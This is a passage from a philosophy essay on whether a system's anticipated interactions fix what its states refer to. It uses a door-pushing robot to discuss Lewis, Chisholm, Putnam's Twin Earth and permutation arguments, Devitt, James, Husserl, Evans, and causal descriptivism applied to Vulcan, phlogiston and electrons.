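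"There is a doorknob in front of me" is a non-terminating judgment, which means that no finite set of tests can prove or refute it. According to Lewis, its meaning consists of an indefinitely large set of conditionals like the one about grasping, each qualified by "in all likelihood". The statement entails each conditional, and together the conditionals entail the statement. Each conditional is true or false whether or not anyone carries out the action. Lewis thought this emphasis on action set his view apart from logical positivism, which also tied meaning to possible observations.

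A prediction p(t | h) has nearly the same parts. The history takes the place of the cue, the test supplies the action and the experience, and a number replaces "in all likelihood". The mathematics also helps with a difficulty in Lewis's account, which is how anyone could grasp an indefinitely large set of conditionals. If the table has finite rank, a person who has the core predictions and the weights can calculate the other predictions as she needs them.

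Lewis also used the reasoning behind the door example. A success that would have been unlikely if a statement were false can make the statement almost certain. If the robot's first push had worked, the probability of a push-door would have risen from 0.95 to about 0.99. The predicted probability that a pull would work would have fallen from 0.14 to about 0.10, even though the robot had not tried pulling. This illustrates Lewis's point that confirming one conditional affects the probability of the others.

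Lewis distinguished this kind of meaning from what a term denotes, which is the actual things it applies to. In 1929 he had written that terms denote the experiences themselves, but by 1946 he thought that was a confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the conditionals do not directly settle what the denoted things are, except that they satisfy the criteria for applying the term. Lewis therefore relies on fit with those criteria to determine the referent, so his theory has the same problem with mistaken descriptions as any theory of that kind.

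### Chisholm's numb fingertips

In 1948 Roderick Chisholm, a former student of Lewis, raised an objection about cases where one of the perceiver's senses is impaired. Suppose there is a doorknob in front of someone whose fingertips are permanently numb. She seems to see it and has the experience of reaching out, but she feels nothing hard and round. The conditional about grasping is then false, even though the statement about the doorknob is true.

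This is a serious problem for Lewis because he claimed that the statement entails the conditional. Whatever follows from a statement still follows when we add a second statement that is compatible with it. "There is a doorknob here" is compatible with "her fingertips are numb", and the conditional does not follow from the two together, so it does not follow from the first alone. The same problem arises for any conditional about experience, because we can imagine some condition of the observer or the surroundings that would make it false without changing the object.

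Bickhard can accept this more easily than Lewis can, because he starts with the anticipation and allows it any number of presuppositions, rather than trying to derive it from a statement about a thing. But it still follows from Chisholm's point that if a successful push requires the right hinges, no bolt and a working force sensor, then the anticipation is about all of these together and can't by itself be how the robot represents the door.

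In an earlier book, Lewis allowed physical conditions such as good light into the "if" part of his conditionals. By 1946 he had ruled this out, because a person would then have to know about some physical things before she could say what a statement about any of them meant. He now allowed only the appearance of daylight or the feeling of being clear-headed, as part of the cue S.

Lewis's reply to Chisholm, *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948), depended on the words "in all likelihood". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the rule that an entailment still holds when more statements are added does not apply to probabilities. A hard, round feeling can be likely given a doorknob and a reaching hand, but unlikely if the fingertips are also numb. He was right about that. It can be true both that most push-doors open when the robot pushes them and that a bolted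 one doesn't.

However, this is not enough for Lewis. "Likely given a doorknob" relates an experience to a physical object, but Lewis wanted a conditional purely about experience, which the statement about the doorknob would entail and which could therefore help explain what that statement means. The doorknob and the numbness could both be real while that conditional is false. If Lewis relies instead on the relations between probabilities, he has to include those that mention numb fingertips as well as those that don't, and every statement about an object then depends on statements about other objects. W. V. Quine, another of Lewis's students, drew this conclusion. He held that individual statements about physical objects have "no fund of experiential implications to call their own", and that we can test them against experience only in groups. Lewis wrote that his own kind of empiricism would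 be "altogether indefensible" if Chisholm was right.

### How much a history can supply

Lewis also considered different versions of Chisholm's case. If the numbness is recent and she has no sign of it, her past experience still supports the expectation, and the conditional can remain true as a statement of what is likely on her evidence. If her fingertips tingle, the tingling is part of the cue, and a different conditional applies. Predictive state representations extend this second answer by replacing the momentary cue with the entire history. If a robot's failing sensor has given a string of odd readings that morning, p(t | h) can depend on all of them without describing the sensor.

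But a history helps only with conditions that the weights allow for. Suppose the designer had given the robot starting probabilities of 0.90 for a push-door, 0.05 for a pull-door and 0.05 for a bolted door that never opens. The table then has rank three. After two failed pushes, the most likely explanation is a bolt, at about 0.50, and the robot should expect a pull to work with probability 0.38. The robot that knows only two types expects 0.75. Both robots have taken the same actions, received the same readings and updated correctly, but their predictions differ because their designers made different assumptions.

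Chisholm's case is most awkward when the numbness is lifelong. Someone who has never had feeling in her fingertips has never felt anything hard and round after reaching for a doorknob. Predictions based on her history would rightly leave that feeling out, but she can think that there is a doorknob in front of her as well as anyone can. Roderick Firth, whom Lewis also taught, suggested that her experience doesn't matter, because the expectation is part of what the rest of us mean by "doorknob". Lewis could say that she means something a little different, since he accepted that the sensory criteria for a word might vary between people. But then she and her neighbour attach different conditionals to the knob they are both looking at, so the conditionals can't be what makes it the same knob.

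A robot whose force sensor has jammed at a high reading is like someone who has just lost her sense of touch. Every push ends in state S. If the robot's weights allow for such a fault, then after enough failures at enough doors it will expect pushes to end that way, and its predictions will be accurate. In that respect conditioning on history does answer Chisholm, because the numb fingertips no longer produce a false expectation. But these predictions follow from the history and the weights together, and no part of them follows from the push-door's presence. To find out whether the fault lies in the sensor or in the building, the robot could push a curtain, which should give way. That test is informative only if nothing solid is behind the curtain. A failed push counts against the whole combination of door, bolt, arm and sensor, and how far the robot should change its mind about the door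 depends on what it already believes about the rest.

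## Why the same anticipations can fit different objects

Even if the robot had enough experience that all its predictions at every door in the building came true, its anticipations would not determine what its states are about, for three reasons. A duplicate of a door may fulfil all the same anticipations. An anticipated reading depends on the sensor and the arm as well as the door, and the anticipation doesn't determine which of these the state is about. And we could assign different referents to all the robot's states at once without making any of its predictions false.

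### Duplicates

The robot is pushing the left of two identical doors in a hotel. Whatever it anticipates about the left door is equally true of the right one. On the description theory, a thought that fits two things equally well refers to neither. Hardly anyone could then think about her own copy of a newspaper, because her thought would fit other copies equally well.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth extends the problem to substances. Twin Earth is a planet almost identical to ours, but the liquid in its rivers and seas is a compound other than H2O, with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and nobody can tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the relevant chemistry, a man called Oscar asks for water on Earth, and his exact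 counterpart asks for "water" on Twin Earth. They have the same beliefs and feelings, and each expects the same things to happen when he drinks or washes. Putnam nevertheless holds that Oscar's word refers only to H2O, and his counterpart's only to XYZ.

A follower of Peirce could reply that different conditionals are true of the two liquids. An electric current would split H2O, but not XYZ, into hydrogen and oxygen. However, to anticipate something is to be ready for it, and neither man is ready for hydrogen to appear, so the test would distinguish the liquids without distinguishing the men's anticipations.

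One might also doubt that "water" could have been about H2O when people knew water only through their interactions with it. The formula would have meant almost nothing to them, and they knew no way to tell H2O from XYZ. On this view, "water" had no physical definition in 1750, and chemists later gave it one that made sense of how people had been using the word. If the rivers had turned out to contain XYZ, chemists would have defined water as XYZ.

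Putnam thinks the referent was already settled. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass. She assumes it is the same liquid as most of what people around her call water, and if it turns out to be gin, she withdraws the example. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of science, so a traveller who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. Putnam thinks that chemists discovered what "water" referred to by investigating the liquid people had been drinking, whereas his opponent thinks that they partly decided it in investigating that same liquid.

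Causal links seem to offer the best reply to the problem of duplicates. Oscar's word is about H2O because he has been drinking and pointing at H2O, and the robot's state is about the left door because its arm is pressing against that door. Philosophers disagree about which causal links count, but most of their theories would distinguish a door the robot is touching from one it has never been near.

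The drawback is that the referent depends on facts the system may not have access to. If someone switched the robot off and moved it to an identical corridor in another hotel, it would next push a different door, although nothing in its memory had changed. Bickhard argued that whatever determines content must be accessible to the system. This reply is incompatible with that requirement, at least for the referent.

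### Why a more exact address does not help

Including a location in the anticipation may not be enough to single out one door. The robot could represent the door as being at a certain latitude and longitude, but a very large universe may contain another Earth with a door at the same latitude and longitude. A longer address could also specify the planet and galaxy, but it would need one more digit each time the number of places to distinguish grew tenfold. Nobody uses addresses long enough to guarantee that they are unique in the whole universe. People still refer to doors successfully, so their success can't depend on unique addresses.

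A longer address also needs a starting point. We measure longitude from Greenwich, but the other Earth has its own Greenwich, so even coordinates pick out a place only relative to whoever is using them. Our Greenwich is the one we can travel to or receive a signal from.

The network address 127.0.0.1 always leads a computer back to itself, so the machine it reaches depends on which computer uses it. Similarly, which door "the door in front of me" refers to depends on who uses the phrase. A visitor lost in an amusement park may not know where she is relative to the entrance, but she can still walk to the Ferris wheel on her left.

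This argument concerns places and particular things. Showing that every reference to a class also depends on a standpoint would take a further argument. The robot's position helps determine which door its state is about, but the door exists whether or not anyone refers to it.

Another response, drawing on Quine and the philosopher Paul Grice, is to treat reference as a kind of communication. On this view, words are connected to things only through the people who use them. A speaker says "the left one" because, given her model of her listener, she expects those words to direct him to a certain door. Once we have explained how people model one another, we should stop asking what the words really indicate. This fits Donnellan's party guest, who could have used any words that drew attention to the right man.

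But a speaker needs a particular door in mind before she can choose words that will lead someone else to it. The robot can also be wrong about the door it is pushing without communicating with anyone. Duplicates are a problem here too, because a speaker and a listener on Twin Earth would have the same models of each other as their counterparts on Earth but would end up at a different door.

### Depth

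Even if there were only one door, the robot's anticipation would not determine which part of the causal chain it refers to. When the robot anticipates a low force reading, it relies on the voltage in the sensor, the strain in the arm, the surface of the door and the door as a whole. Someone who expects to keep seeing a doorknob similarly has expectations about her retina, the light that reaches it, the knob's front surface and the whole knob. Philosophers call the near end of such a chain proximal and the far end distal. The robot's location doesn't determine the referent either, because the sensor and the door are in the same place and both contribute to the reading.

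Bickhard used a similar list of causes to argue against the view that a state represents whatever it corresponds to. His own account has the same difficulty, because the outcomes that a system anticipates are internal states, and these depend on everything along the causal chain that produces them.

Several candidates can also be at the same distance. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, asks what connects the name "Nana" to his late cat rather than to a part of her or a stretch of her life, and what connects the word "cat" to cats rather than to felines or mammals. Anyone who stroked Nana was in contact with all of these. Devitt calls this the qua-problem, from the Latin for "as", and doubts that causal-historical theories can solve it alone.

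The best reply to the problem of depth is that a system that moves can use more than a single reading. Suppose a door 2 metres high and 4 metres away forms an image 2 millimetres high in the robot's camera. The image's height is proportional to the door's height divided by its distance, so a half-sized door 2 metres away would produce the same image. But if the robot drives one metre forward, the image of the full-sized door grows to 2.7 millimetres, and that of the half-sized door to 4.

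As the robot moves, the image changes but the door's height doesn't. If the robot stores that height and tracks its distance from the door, it can predict both the image from anywhere in the corridor and where its arm will meet resistance. The door causes what both the camera and the arm detect. The purpose of the predictions also matters. The robot pushes to get through, which requires the door to move. If it only needed a low force reading, it could extend its arm in empty air.

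These considerations favour the view that the robot's state is about the door, but they do not rule out that it is about the readings. A table of the images at every distance would contain the same predictions as the stored height, and a predictive state representation uses only predicted readings. To conclude that the state is about the door, we have to assume that a state used in this way is about the common source of the readings rather than the pattern in them.

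The reply also depends on what a system can do. A bacterium that only swims or tumbles has few ways to compare one viewpoint with another, so the reply gives little reason to think it represents a distal object. A system also can't tell a door from a good enough substitute by moving. If an engineer connected the robot's motors and sensors to a simulator, the images would grow as expected whenever the wheels turned, but their common source would be a computer program.

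### Reinterpretation

Putnam's permutation argument doesn't require the objects to resemble each other, as duplicates do, or to be connected, as the stages of a causal chain are. A permutation assigns to every object an object, possibly the same one, so that each object is used exactly once. Suppose the robot stores some sentences about the corridor, and a permutation swaps the left door with the fire extinguisher and the right door with the lift. We then use this permutation to change what every name refers to and what every predicate applies to.

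| Expression | Standard interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" | The left door | The fire extinguisher |
| "Right" | The right door | The lift |
| "is stuck" | Applies only to the left door | Applies only to the fire extinguisher |
| "is beside" | Relates the left door to the right door | Relates the fire extinguisher to the lift |

"Left is stuck" is still true, because "is stuck" now applies to the fire extinguisher. "Right is stuck" is still false.

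The method works for any set of sentences. If π is the permutation, a name that referred to a now refers to π(a), and a predicate that applied to the members of a set F now applies to π(x) for each x in F. Since π(a) is in the new set exactly when a was in the old one, every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences about relations and sentences containing "all" or "some" also keep theirs, because the permutation covers every object. The same is true of a prediction such as "if the robot pushes Left, the force stays low", provided that we also reinterpret "pushes" and "force".

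Kulic (2007) explains in *Reference and Reinterpretation* that Putnam holds two kinds of constraint fixed. Theoretical constraints are the axioms that relate a theory's terms to one another, and operational constraints link its sentences to the observations that would make them true. Even a theory that satisfied all these constraints and made no false predictions would be true on many interpretations.

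Requiring a reinterpretation to preserve a sentence's truth value in other possible situations doesn't settle what its words refer to either. Putnam invents the words "cat\*" and "mat\*" to show this. In situations where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cats and mats\* are mats. In all other situations, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are quarks, and a cherry can't be on a quark. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is therefore true in exactly the situations where "a cat is on a mat" is true, even though cats\* are in fact cherries.

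According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam meant the result as a refutation of metaphysical realism, the view that truth is a correspondence between our words and a world independent of our minds. He thought that if realism left open whether "cat" refers to cats or cherries, we should reject realism rather than accept that indeterminacy. So, as Kulic points out, we don't answer Putnam by observing that we can obviously tell a correct use of "bicycle" from an incorrect one. Putnam agrees that we can, and he challenges the realist to explain how.

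Bickhard could object that the robot's anticipations are not sentences, and that state D makes the pushing routine available whatever anyone takes D to refer to. That is true, but it does not help us say what D refers to. If the only requirement is that the robot's anticipations come true, a permuted assignment of referents meets it just as well as the standard one.

A causal theorist will say that "cat" refers to cats because it has the right causal link to cats and not to cherries. Putnam replies that this is just more theory. It adds a sentence containing the word "causes", and we can reinterpret that word as easily as any other. Devitt thinks this begs the question. The causal theorist does not claim that a sentence about causation fixes what "cat" refers to. She claims that causation itself does so, whether or not anyone has a theory about it. A rope holds a boat to the quay whatever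 the word "rope" means in the harbour regulations. Clark Glymour made the same reply independently, and David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, endorsed it. (He is not the C. I. Lewis who wrote about doorknobs.)

Putnam later argued that a cat's being on a mat and a cat\*'s being on a mat\* are the same event, so nothing could be causally linked to one without being linked to the other. Devitt finds this hard to accept, but replies that even if it were true, it would concern only the events. According to the causal theory, "cat" refers to cats because of a link to cats, and cats and cherries have different causes and effects.

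By 1997 Devitt no longer thought that the causal reply was enough. "Cat" also has some causal links to dogs, which we could use to define another relation, reference\*, between "cat" and dogs. The causal theorist must explain why reference matters and reference\* doesn't. Devitt answers that reference helps explain what people do. Suppose a woman sees Nana, thinks that she loves that cat, and strokes her. We can explain why seeing Nana produced the thought and why the woman stroked her if we interpret the thought as being about Nana, but not if we interpret it as being about dogs.

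Devitt applies the same idea to beliefs of the form "if I do x, I will get y", which are close to anticipations. If the person's theory of the world is free of error and she acts on such a belief, "y" must refer to what she gets. On the permuted interpretation, "y" refers to something she may not get.

That last argument works against Putnam, who discusses a theory without false predictions, but it does not extend to mistaken beliefs. Someone may believe that she will get a martini if she takes a certain glass, but get water instead. It doesn't follow that "martini" refers to water. We still need to explain what connects a thought to its object when acting on the thought does not bring the expected result.

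Devitt acknowledges other problems with the reply. When we call his cat Nana the cause of a thought, we treat the light in the room as a background condition, and Putnam argues that this choice reflects our interests and not the structure of the world. Devitt is prepared to accept this but still assumes that something in nature distinguishes the link between "Nana" and his cat from any link between "Nana" and the neighbour's dog. He admits he has nothing interesting to say in support of this assumption. If it were false, a strict physicalist would have to give up reference, along with the central notions of psychology, economics and history, which also depend on causal explanation. Devitt suggests that many people would sooner give up strict physicalism. Nobody has yet worked out the details of the causal relation either, and the qua-problem is one of the main obstacles.

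### Meaning without a referent

One could avoid all these problems by denying that meaning requires reference to an object. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) do so for conscious experience in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*. They work within integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causal relations inside the physical system that supports it. On their account, this structure is the whole meaning of the experience. The meaning is the same whether a stimulus triggers the structure or it arises in a dream.

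A small simulated network called B1 illustrates the idea. It has 13 units that can each be on or off. Eight relay the input from a row of eight sensors, four respond to patterns in that input, and the last tends to turn on when any of those four does. B1 responds to "segments", which are two or three neighbouring active sensors with inactive ones on either side.

Mayner and colleagues present a segment of three active sensors to B1 in three simulated environments. The first contains a process that generates three-sensor segments, so B1's response has something to refer to. The second contains only processes that generate two-sensor segments, but two of these segments sometimes overlap and look like a longer one. The third is pure noise, in which all patterns are equally likely and a three-sensor segment occasionally turns up by chance. In the examples they give, B1 enters the same state each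 time. According to the theory, the corresponding experience would be the same in all three environments, even though only the first contains a causal feature for it to refer to.

The activity of the units alone does not determine the meaning. A network called B2 has the same layout as B1, but it responds when either one sensor or three neighbouring sensors are active. A three-sensor segment produces the same activity in both networks. According to the theory, the segment still has a different meaning for each network, because the two would respond differently to other inputs. The account resembles Bickhard's in this respect, since the frog's anticipations also depend on how it would respond in situations that may never occur.

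These simulations illustrate the theory but do not test it. For simplicity, Mayner and colleagues treat the networks as parts of larger conscious systems, and they do not check that the networks meet the theory's requirements in every state. A causal theorist can accept all the results, because she would also expect the same input to put B1 in the same state, and she could say that this state has a referent in one environment and not in the others. She disagrees only about whether the referent is part of the meaning.

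The intrinsic account handles cases with no referent well. "Vampire" and "werewolf" mean different things though neither refers to anything, and someone can dream of a door that does not exist. The account also allows for a looser relation to the world. Mayner and colleagues expect evolution and learning to have shaped brains so that many experiences correspond to features of the environment that matter for survival. They propose a measure called matching, which compares how rich and varied a system's structures are when triggered by an environment and when triggered by random input. B1 matched an environment with many segments better than B2 did, while B2 matched better than B1 in an environment with many of the patterns B2 prefers.

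But matching relates a system to an environment as a whole. If two identical sources produced segments, we could not tell from a high score which one had produced the segment B1 was responding to.

The intrinsic account also has trouble explaining misdescription. When two short segments overlap, we would naturally say that B1 has mistaken them for a single long one. On the intrinsic account, B1's state has its full meaning whether or not there are any short segments, so it is not about them. Mayner and colleagues compare the relation between an experience and its environment to an adaptation, an interpretation that works well enough. But an interpretation can work badly without being false of anything in particular. For B1 to be wrong about the two short segments, its state has to be about them, even though it presents them as one long segment.

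## How a mistaken description can stay attached to its object

B1's state can present the two short segments as a single long one and still be about them, if what ties the state to the segments is separate from how it presents them. Several philosophers explain misdescription by separating what picks out an object from what describes it, so that the description can be false without changing which object is picked out.

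William James, Edmund Husserl, Robert Cummins and Gareth Evans each held a version of this view. For James, a thought's object is the thing it would lead to. Husserl relies on the thinker's sense that she is still dealing with the same thing, Cummins on a representation's job within a system, and Evans on the source of the thinker's information.

James and Husserl matter most to the theory of anticipated interaction because their accounts seem to need only anticipations. But they may also rely on contact in a stronger sense than Bickhard's, meaning a causal link between a vehicle and a particular object, through which anticipations about that object succeed or fail.

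### James's tigers

*The Meaning of Truth* (1909) collects papers by William James, a friend of Peirce and fellow pragmatist, on how ideas come to be true of things. In an 1895 address, he asks what it means for people in an American lecture hall to know the tigers in India. He answers that their thought points to the tigers because of what would happen if they followed it up. They would reject a jaguar presented as a tiger and accept a real tiger. They could even sail to India, hunt tigers and bring home the skins. The thought points to the tigers even if nobody sails, just as a stone in one field may fit a hole in another even if nobody carries it there.

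These conditionals about actions and outcomes disagree when the thinker is badly mistaken. Suppose a woman believes that tigers have spots. She would accept a jaguar and reject a tiger, so by the recognition test her idea is about jaguars. But if she sailed to India and asked for tigers, people would take her to striped animals. The recognition test picks out whatever fits her sense of "tiger", so only the voyage leads her to the animal she has misdescribed. The voyage succeeds because tigers live in India and because the word she learned goes back to people who had met them. Her anticipations supply neither fact, so anticipation alone does not explain how her idea refers to tigers. James's *The Meaning of Truth* in effect concedes this by calling pointing a commonplace relation "if you once grant a connecting world to be there".

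In a paper he read in 1884, James separates picking out an object from describing it more sharply. Resemblance can't pick out an object, because a feeling may resemble many things equally, and eggs resemble one another without representing one another. We can tell which target a gun was aimed at by seeing which one it breaks, and James looks for an equally plain test for thought. He imagines dreaming of a man's death just as the man dies. If this happened once, we would call it a coincidence. If he often had such dreams, accurate in every detail, and acted on them when he woke, we would start to think that they were about the real deaths. If he could change the real events by dreaming, we would have no doubt.

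James concludes that a feeling knows whatever it both resembles and operates on, directly or indirectly. He calls a feeling that resembles something without operating on it a dream, and one that operates on something without resembling it an error. In the case of the two doors, this correctly implies that the robot is in error about the left-hand door, because its arm is pressing on that door but its state fits the right-hand one. This answer depends on the arm's contact with the door.

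James later thought he had overemphasized operating, since we can think about many things we never act on. In a 1904 paper he imagines sitting in his library and thinking of Harvard's Memorial Hall, ten minutes' walk away. He may have a clear image of it, a dim one or only the name. He meant that hall if he can lead someone there and feels on arrival that his idea has reached its end. Otherwise he did not mean it, however much his image resembled it. James even says that whatever ends the walk was, for that reason, what the idea "had in mind".

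That seems too generous, because if he took a wrong turning, came to a similar hall and felt satisfied, that hall would become the one he had been thinking of all along, so he could not have made a mistake. To call it the wrong hall, we need something other than how the walk ended to settle which hall he had in mind.

James himself faces the problem of duplicates in a paper about Julius Caesar. He imagines a universe containing only the dead Caesar and James's statement that Caesar existed. If there had been two Caesars, nothing in that universe would show which one he meant. His remedy is to add the effects of both Caesar and the statement. Caesar wrote a manuscript, James has a reprint of it, and he can say that he means the man who wrote it. He notes that this chain includes events from before he spoke. James thus openly relies on contact, through a causal link that runs from Caesar through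 the manuscript to the reader. Anticipation still plays a part, because a thinker can follow the link back by knowing what to do next, such as which book to fetch.

### Husserl's ball

Husserl founded phenomenology, the study of experience as it is for the person who has it. His account relies less on contact with the object. Yao (2007), in *Dharmakīrti and Husserl on Negative Judgments*, recounts Husserl's example of someone looking at a red ball. From the front it looks evenly red and round, and she anticipates that the back will be the same. When she walks round it or turns it, she finds that the back is green and dented. She concludes that it is not entirely red and not a perfect sphere, and in both conclusions "it" refers to the ball she has been looking at from the start.

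"It" stays the same because of what Husserl calls the determinable X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, seeing a thing involves a "horizon" of further experiences that one more or less anticipates, such as how a table will look from the other side. These experiences belong together because they share a sense of identity through time, which is the X. As a first approximation, two of a person's experiences have the same X if and only if she believes that they represent the same object. One could compare the X to the number on a file, which stays the same when the entry changes from "red all over" to "red in front, green behind".

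In Bickhard's account of the toy block, the child's anticipations were all reachable from one another, but the account had no rule for what should happen to the group when one of them failed. Adding an X lets the child treat a failure as information about the same thing, so she can correct her description without starting a new one.

She may also be wrong to do so. Yao applies Husserl's analysis to someone who walks into a colleague's office expecting to find him there, and sees only the desk, the chairs and some books. This also disappoints an anticipation, but the visitor concludes that the colleague is out, and doesn't change the description of him. Likewise, when the back of the ball turns out green, the person looking at it can explain the same failed anticipation by deciding that the ball has a green back, that someone has swapped it for another ball, or that the light makes it look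 green.

Suppose that someone really does swap the balls while she is walking behind a pillar. She believes she has seen one ball from two sides, so her two experiences share an X, although they are of two different balls. The X therefore captures which experiences she takes to be of one thing, but not which thing they are of. An X can even remain after she stops believing that anything is there. According to *Analyses concerning passive and active synthesis* (2001), the English edition of Husserl's lectures, the same perceptual object can appear as certain, then as doubtful and then as not existing. This helps to explain how a person can deny the existence of the thing she thought she saw. But the X can't itself be a ball, because it remains even when she discovers that no ball is there.

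Husserl can also appeal to context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he recognized that two people who both think "I am here" have thoughts of the same type about different people and places. He concluded that the content of such a thought depends on its general meaning together with the context in which someone thinks it. Context can tie the X to the ball on this table because the thinker is facing that ball and seeing it. So Husserl, too, needs contact to get from an intended object to an actual one.

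### Cummins's targets and Evans's sources

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Cummins distinguishes a representation's content from its target, which is whatever the system is supposed to be representing on that occasion. He does not use anticipation to fix the target. For example, one component of a chess program might have the job of recording the current position, and it might record a knight on f5 when the knight is on f3. The content of the record is a position with a knight on f5, and the record represents that position perfectly. It is wrong because the component's job is to represent the position on the board. The same record could be correct in the component that works out what might happen two moves later.

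This explains how a description can fit one thing and be false of another. The target doesn't depend on what the record contains, so even a completely wrong record has the same target. The target also doesn't depend on the program's anticipations. If the program tries to move the knight from f5 and the move is illegal, the failure reveals an error, but the record had the same target before the attempt.

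However, the component's job description does not pick out a particular board. Two copies of the program may be playing separate games in the same room, and in both copies the component's job is to record the current position. The two records have different targets because a cable or camera connects each copy to a different board. Cummins's target is more specific than a type only if we count this connection among the circumstances in which the component does its job.

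In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), Evans agrees with Kripke that causes matter, but thinks Kripke chose the wrong ones. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. The name's first use traces back to the mainland, but people today use it to refer to the island. Evans explains this by the source of their information. A speaker associates a body of information with a name, and normally refers to the dominant source of that information. She can do so even if some of the information is wrong. Similarly, a careless surveyor may get half the coastline wrong, but his map is still a map of Madagascar because that is the island he surveyed.

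So the object is the source, and the description is wrong wherever it is false of the source. Anticipations can be part of the description, but they do not help select the object. For Evans, dominance depends on both the number of facts that come from a source and whatever explains the speaker's interest in the thing, but he gives no exact measure of it.

An object can be present without being the source of what someone sees. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao imagines a woman facing a cat while a device intercepts the signals from her eyes and feeds her brain an image of a different cat. When she says "Let's call her Nana", she does not name the cat in front of her. Someone who sees a real cat through coloured glass can name it, although she has its colour wrong. Both images are false of the cat in the room, but the coloured image comes from that cat.

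### Vulcan, phlogiston and the limits of misdescription

Not every false description has an object. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier produced one that did and one that did not. In 1846 he calculated from irregularities in the motion of Uranus where an unseen planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. He had overestimated its average distance from the Sun, putting it at about 36 times the Earth's instead of about 30. In 1859 he used similar reasoning to propose that matter circling closer to the Sun than Mercury caused a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan. A few observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the reports, and in 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the shift with general relativity, his new theory of gravity.

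The names "Neptune" and "Vulcan" both came from calculations about an unseen cause. Such a name refers to the cause only if the cause is something like what was described. Neptune was a planet, as Le Verrier predicted, although he had its distance wrong. The shift in Mercury's orbit, which Vulcan was supposed to explain, is caused by the curvature of space and time around the Sun, which is not a planet. If "Vulcan" referred to whatever causes the shift, it would refer to this curvature, and Le Verrier would absurdly have been right that Vulcan exists.

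Astronomers also needed more than a failed anticipation to give up on Vulcan. Yao describes the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti's rule that failing to perceive a thing proves its absence only if all the conditions for perceiving it are met. Finding nothing during an eclipse is therefore evidence against a planet bright enough to be seen, but not against a cloud of small bodies.

Phlogiston raises the same difficulty in chemistry. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that combustible things contained a substance called phlogiston, which they released when they burned. In fact, burning takes up oxygen. If "phlogiston" refers to whatever causes combustion, it refers to oxygen, and phlogiston exists. To avoid this, some philosophers combine the causal theory with a description, in a view known as causal descriptivism. In a version by Stathis Psillos, which Hao takes as a starting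 point, a term t refers to x if and only if

x causes the phenomena φ, and D(x)

Here D describes how x is supposed to cause the phenomena. Oxygen is involved in combustion, but burning wood doesn't release it, so oxygen doesn't satisfy D. Nothing else does either, so "phlogiston" has no referent.

The difficulty is how much to put into D. "Phlogiston" refers to oxygen if D contains too little, and almost every term of past science fails to refer if it contains too much. Early in the twentieth century, physicists believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times. Quantum mechanics contradicts this, but most people would say that these physicists were wrong about electrons, not that they were talking about nothing. Putnam suggested that we give past scientists the benefit of the doubt and count a term as referring if its users would have accepted a reasonable correction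 of their description. Hao points out that Putnam didn't say what makes a correction reasonable.

Hao's solution is to include the experiment in the description. Physicists in 1910 knew how to build a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a visible track. The track is far too coarse to reveal the limits that quantum mechanics places on position and momentum. So the old description of electrons still works within the chamber, and anyone who follows the old instructions will still detect them. The physicists could say what they had built and how they had used it, even though they could not have known how far their theory would hold.

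Joseph Priestley's work shows that such a link can hold even when the theory behind a description is false. In 1774 he focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he judged "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He named it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and so could absorb more of it from a flame. No part of this explanation is true, but he had the gas in a jar, knew how to make more, and had seen how brightly a candle burned in it. Hao holds that Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described these experiments. On this view, "dephlogisticated air" referred to something even though "phlogiston", a term from the same theory, did not.

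I don't think the condition that D be exactly true can survive, though.

Hao gives J. J. Thomson's 1897 description of the particles in cathode rays as a case of successful reference. Thomson put their ratio of mass to charge at about 1/1,400 of a hydrogen atom's, while the modern figure is about 1/1,840. Hao could say that the particles appeared to have the higher ratio in Thomson's apparatus. But a phlogiston chemist could equally say that when a candle burns in a closed jar, something appears to leave it until the air can hold no more. Hao's answer is that nothing has the properties of phlogiston under any conditions, whereas current physics explains why electrons seemed to behave as they did. That is a reasonable way to tell the cases apart, but it relies on a later judgement about which old descriptions were accurate enough.

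How accurate a description must be to refer to an object seems to depend on the speaker's contact with that object. Priestley could be wrong about almost everything and still refer to the gas because he had it in a jar. Le Verrier had only an effect on Mercury to go on, so his description had to be more accurate. Hao adapts an example from Berent Enç in which a gardener called Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next day he finds a broken teacup. Unless he has inferred something about the culprit, perhaps from tooth marks or footprints, he has no reason to say either that Snowwhite broke the cup or that it didn't. Even if Smith has named the culprit and merely can't recognize it, he has nothing to anticipate about Snowwhite, and so no way to find out that he is wrong about it.

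### Records that merge two people

A description can also go wrong because it has too many sources. Evans imagines someone who gets to know a man slightly. The man's identical twin then secretly takes his place. At first, most of her information comes from the original man, and she is wrong to believe that he is the person in the room. After she has known the twin for a long time, most of it comes from the twin, and her mistake is now about when she first met him. In between, neither man is the main source, and she has confused the two rather than mistaken one for the other.

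Unnsteinsson (2019), in *The Edenic Theory of Reference*, defines confusion as a false belief about identity, either that two things are one or that one thing is two. In one example, a speaker takes the twins Bill and Biff for a single man called "Biff". Standing in front of Biff, he says that Biff was wearing a different shirt yesterday. He is remembering Bill, but his listeners will take him to be talking about Biff.

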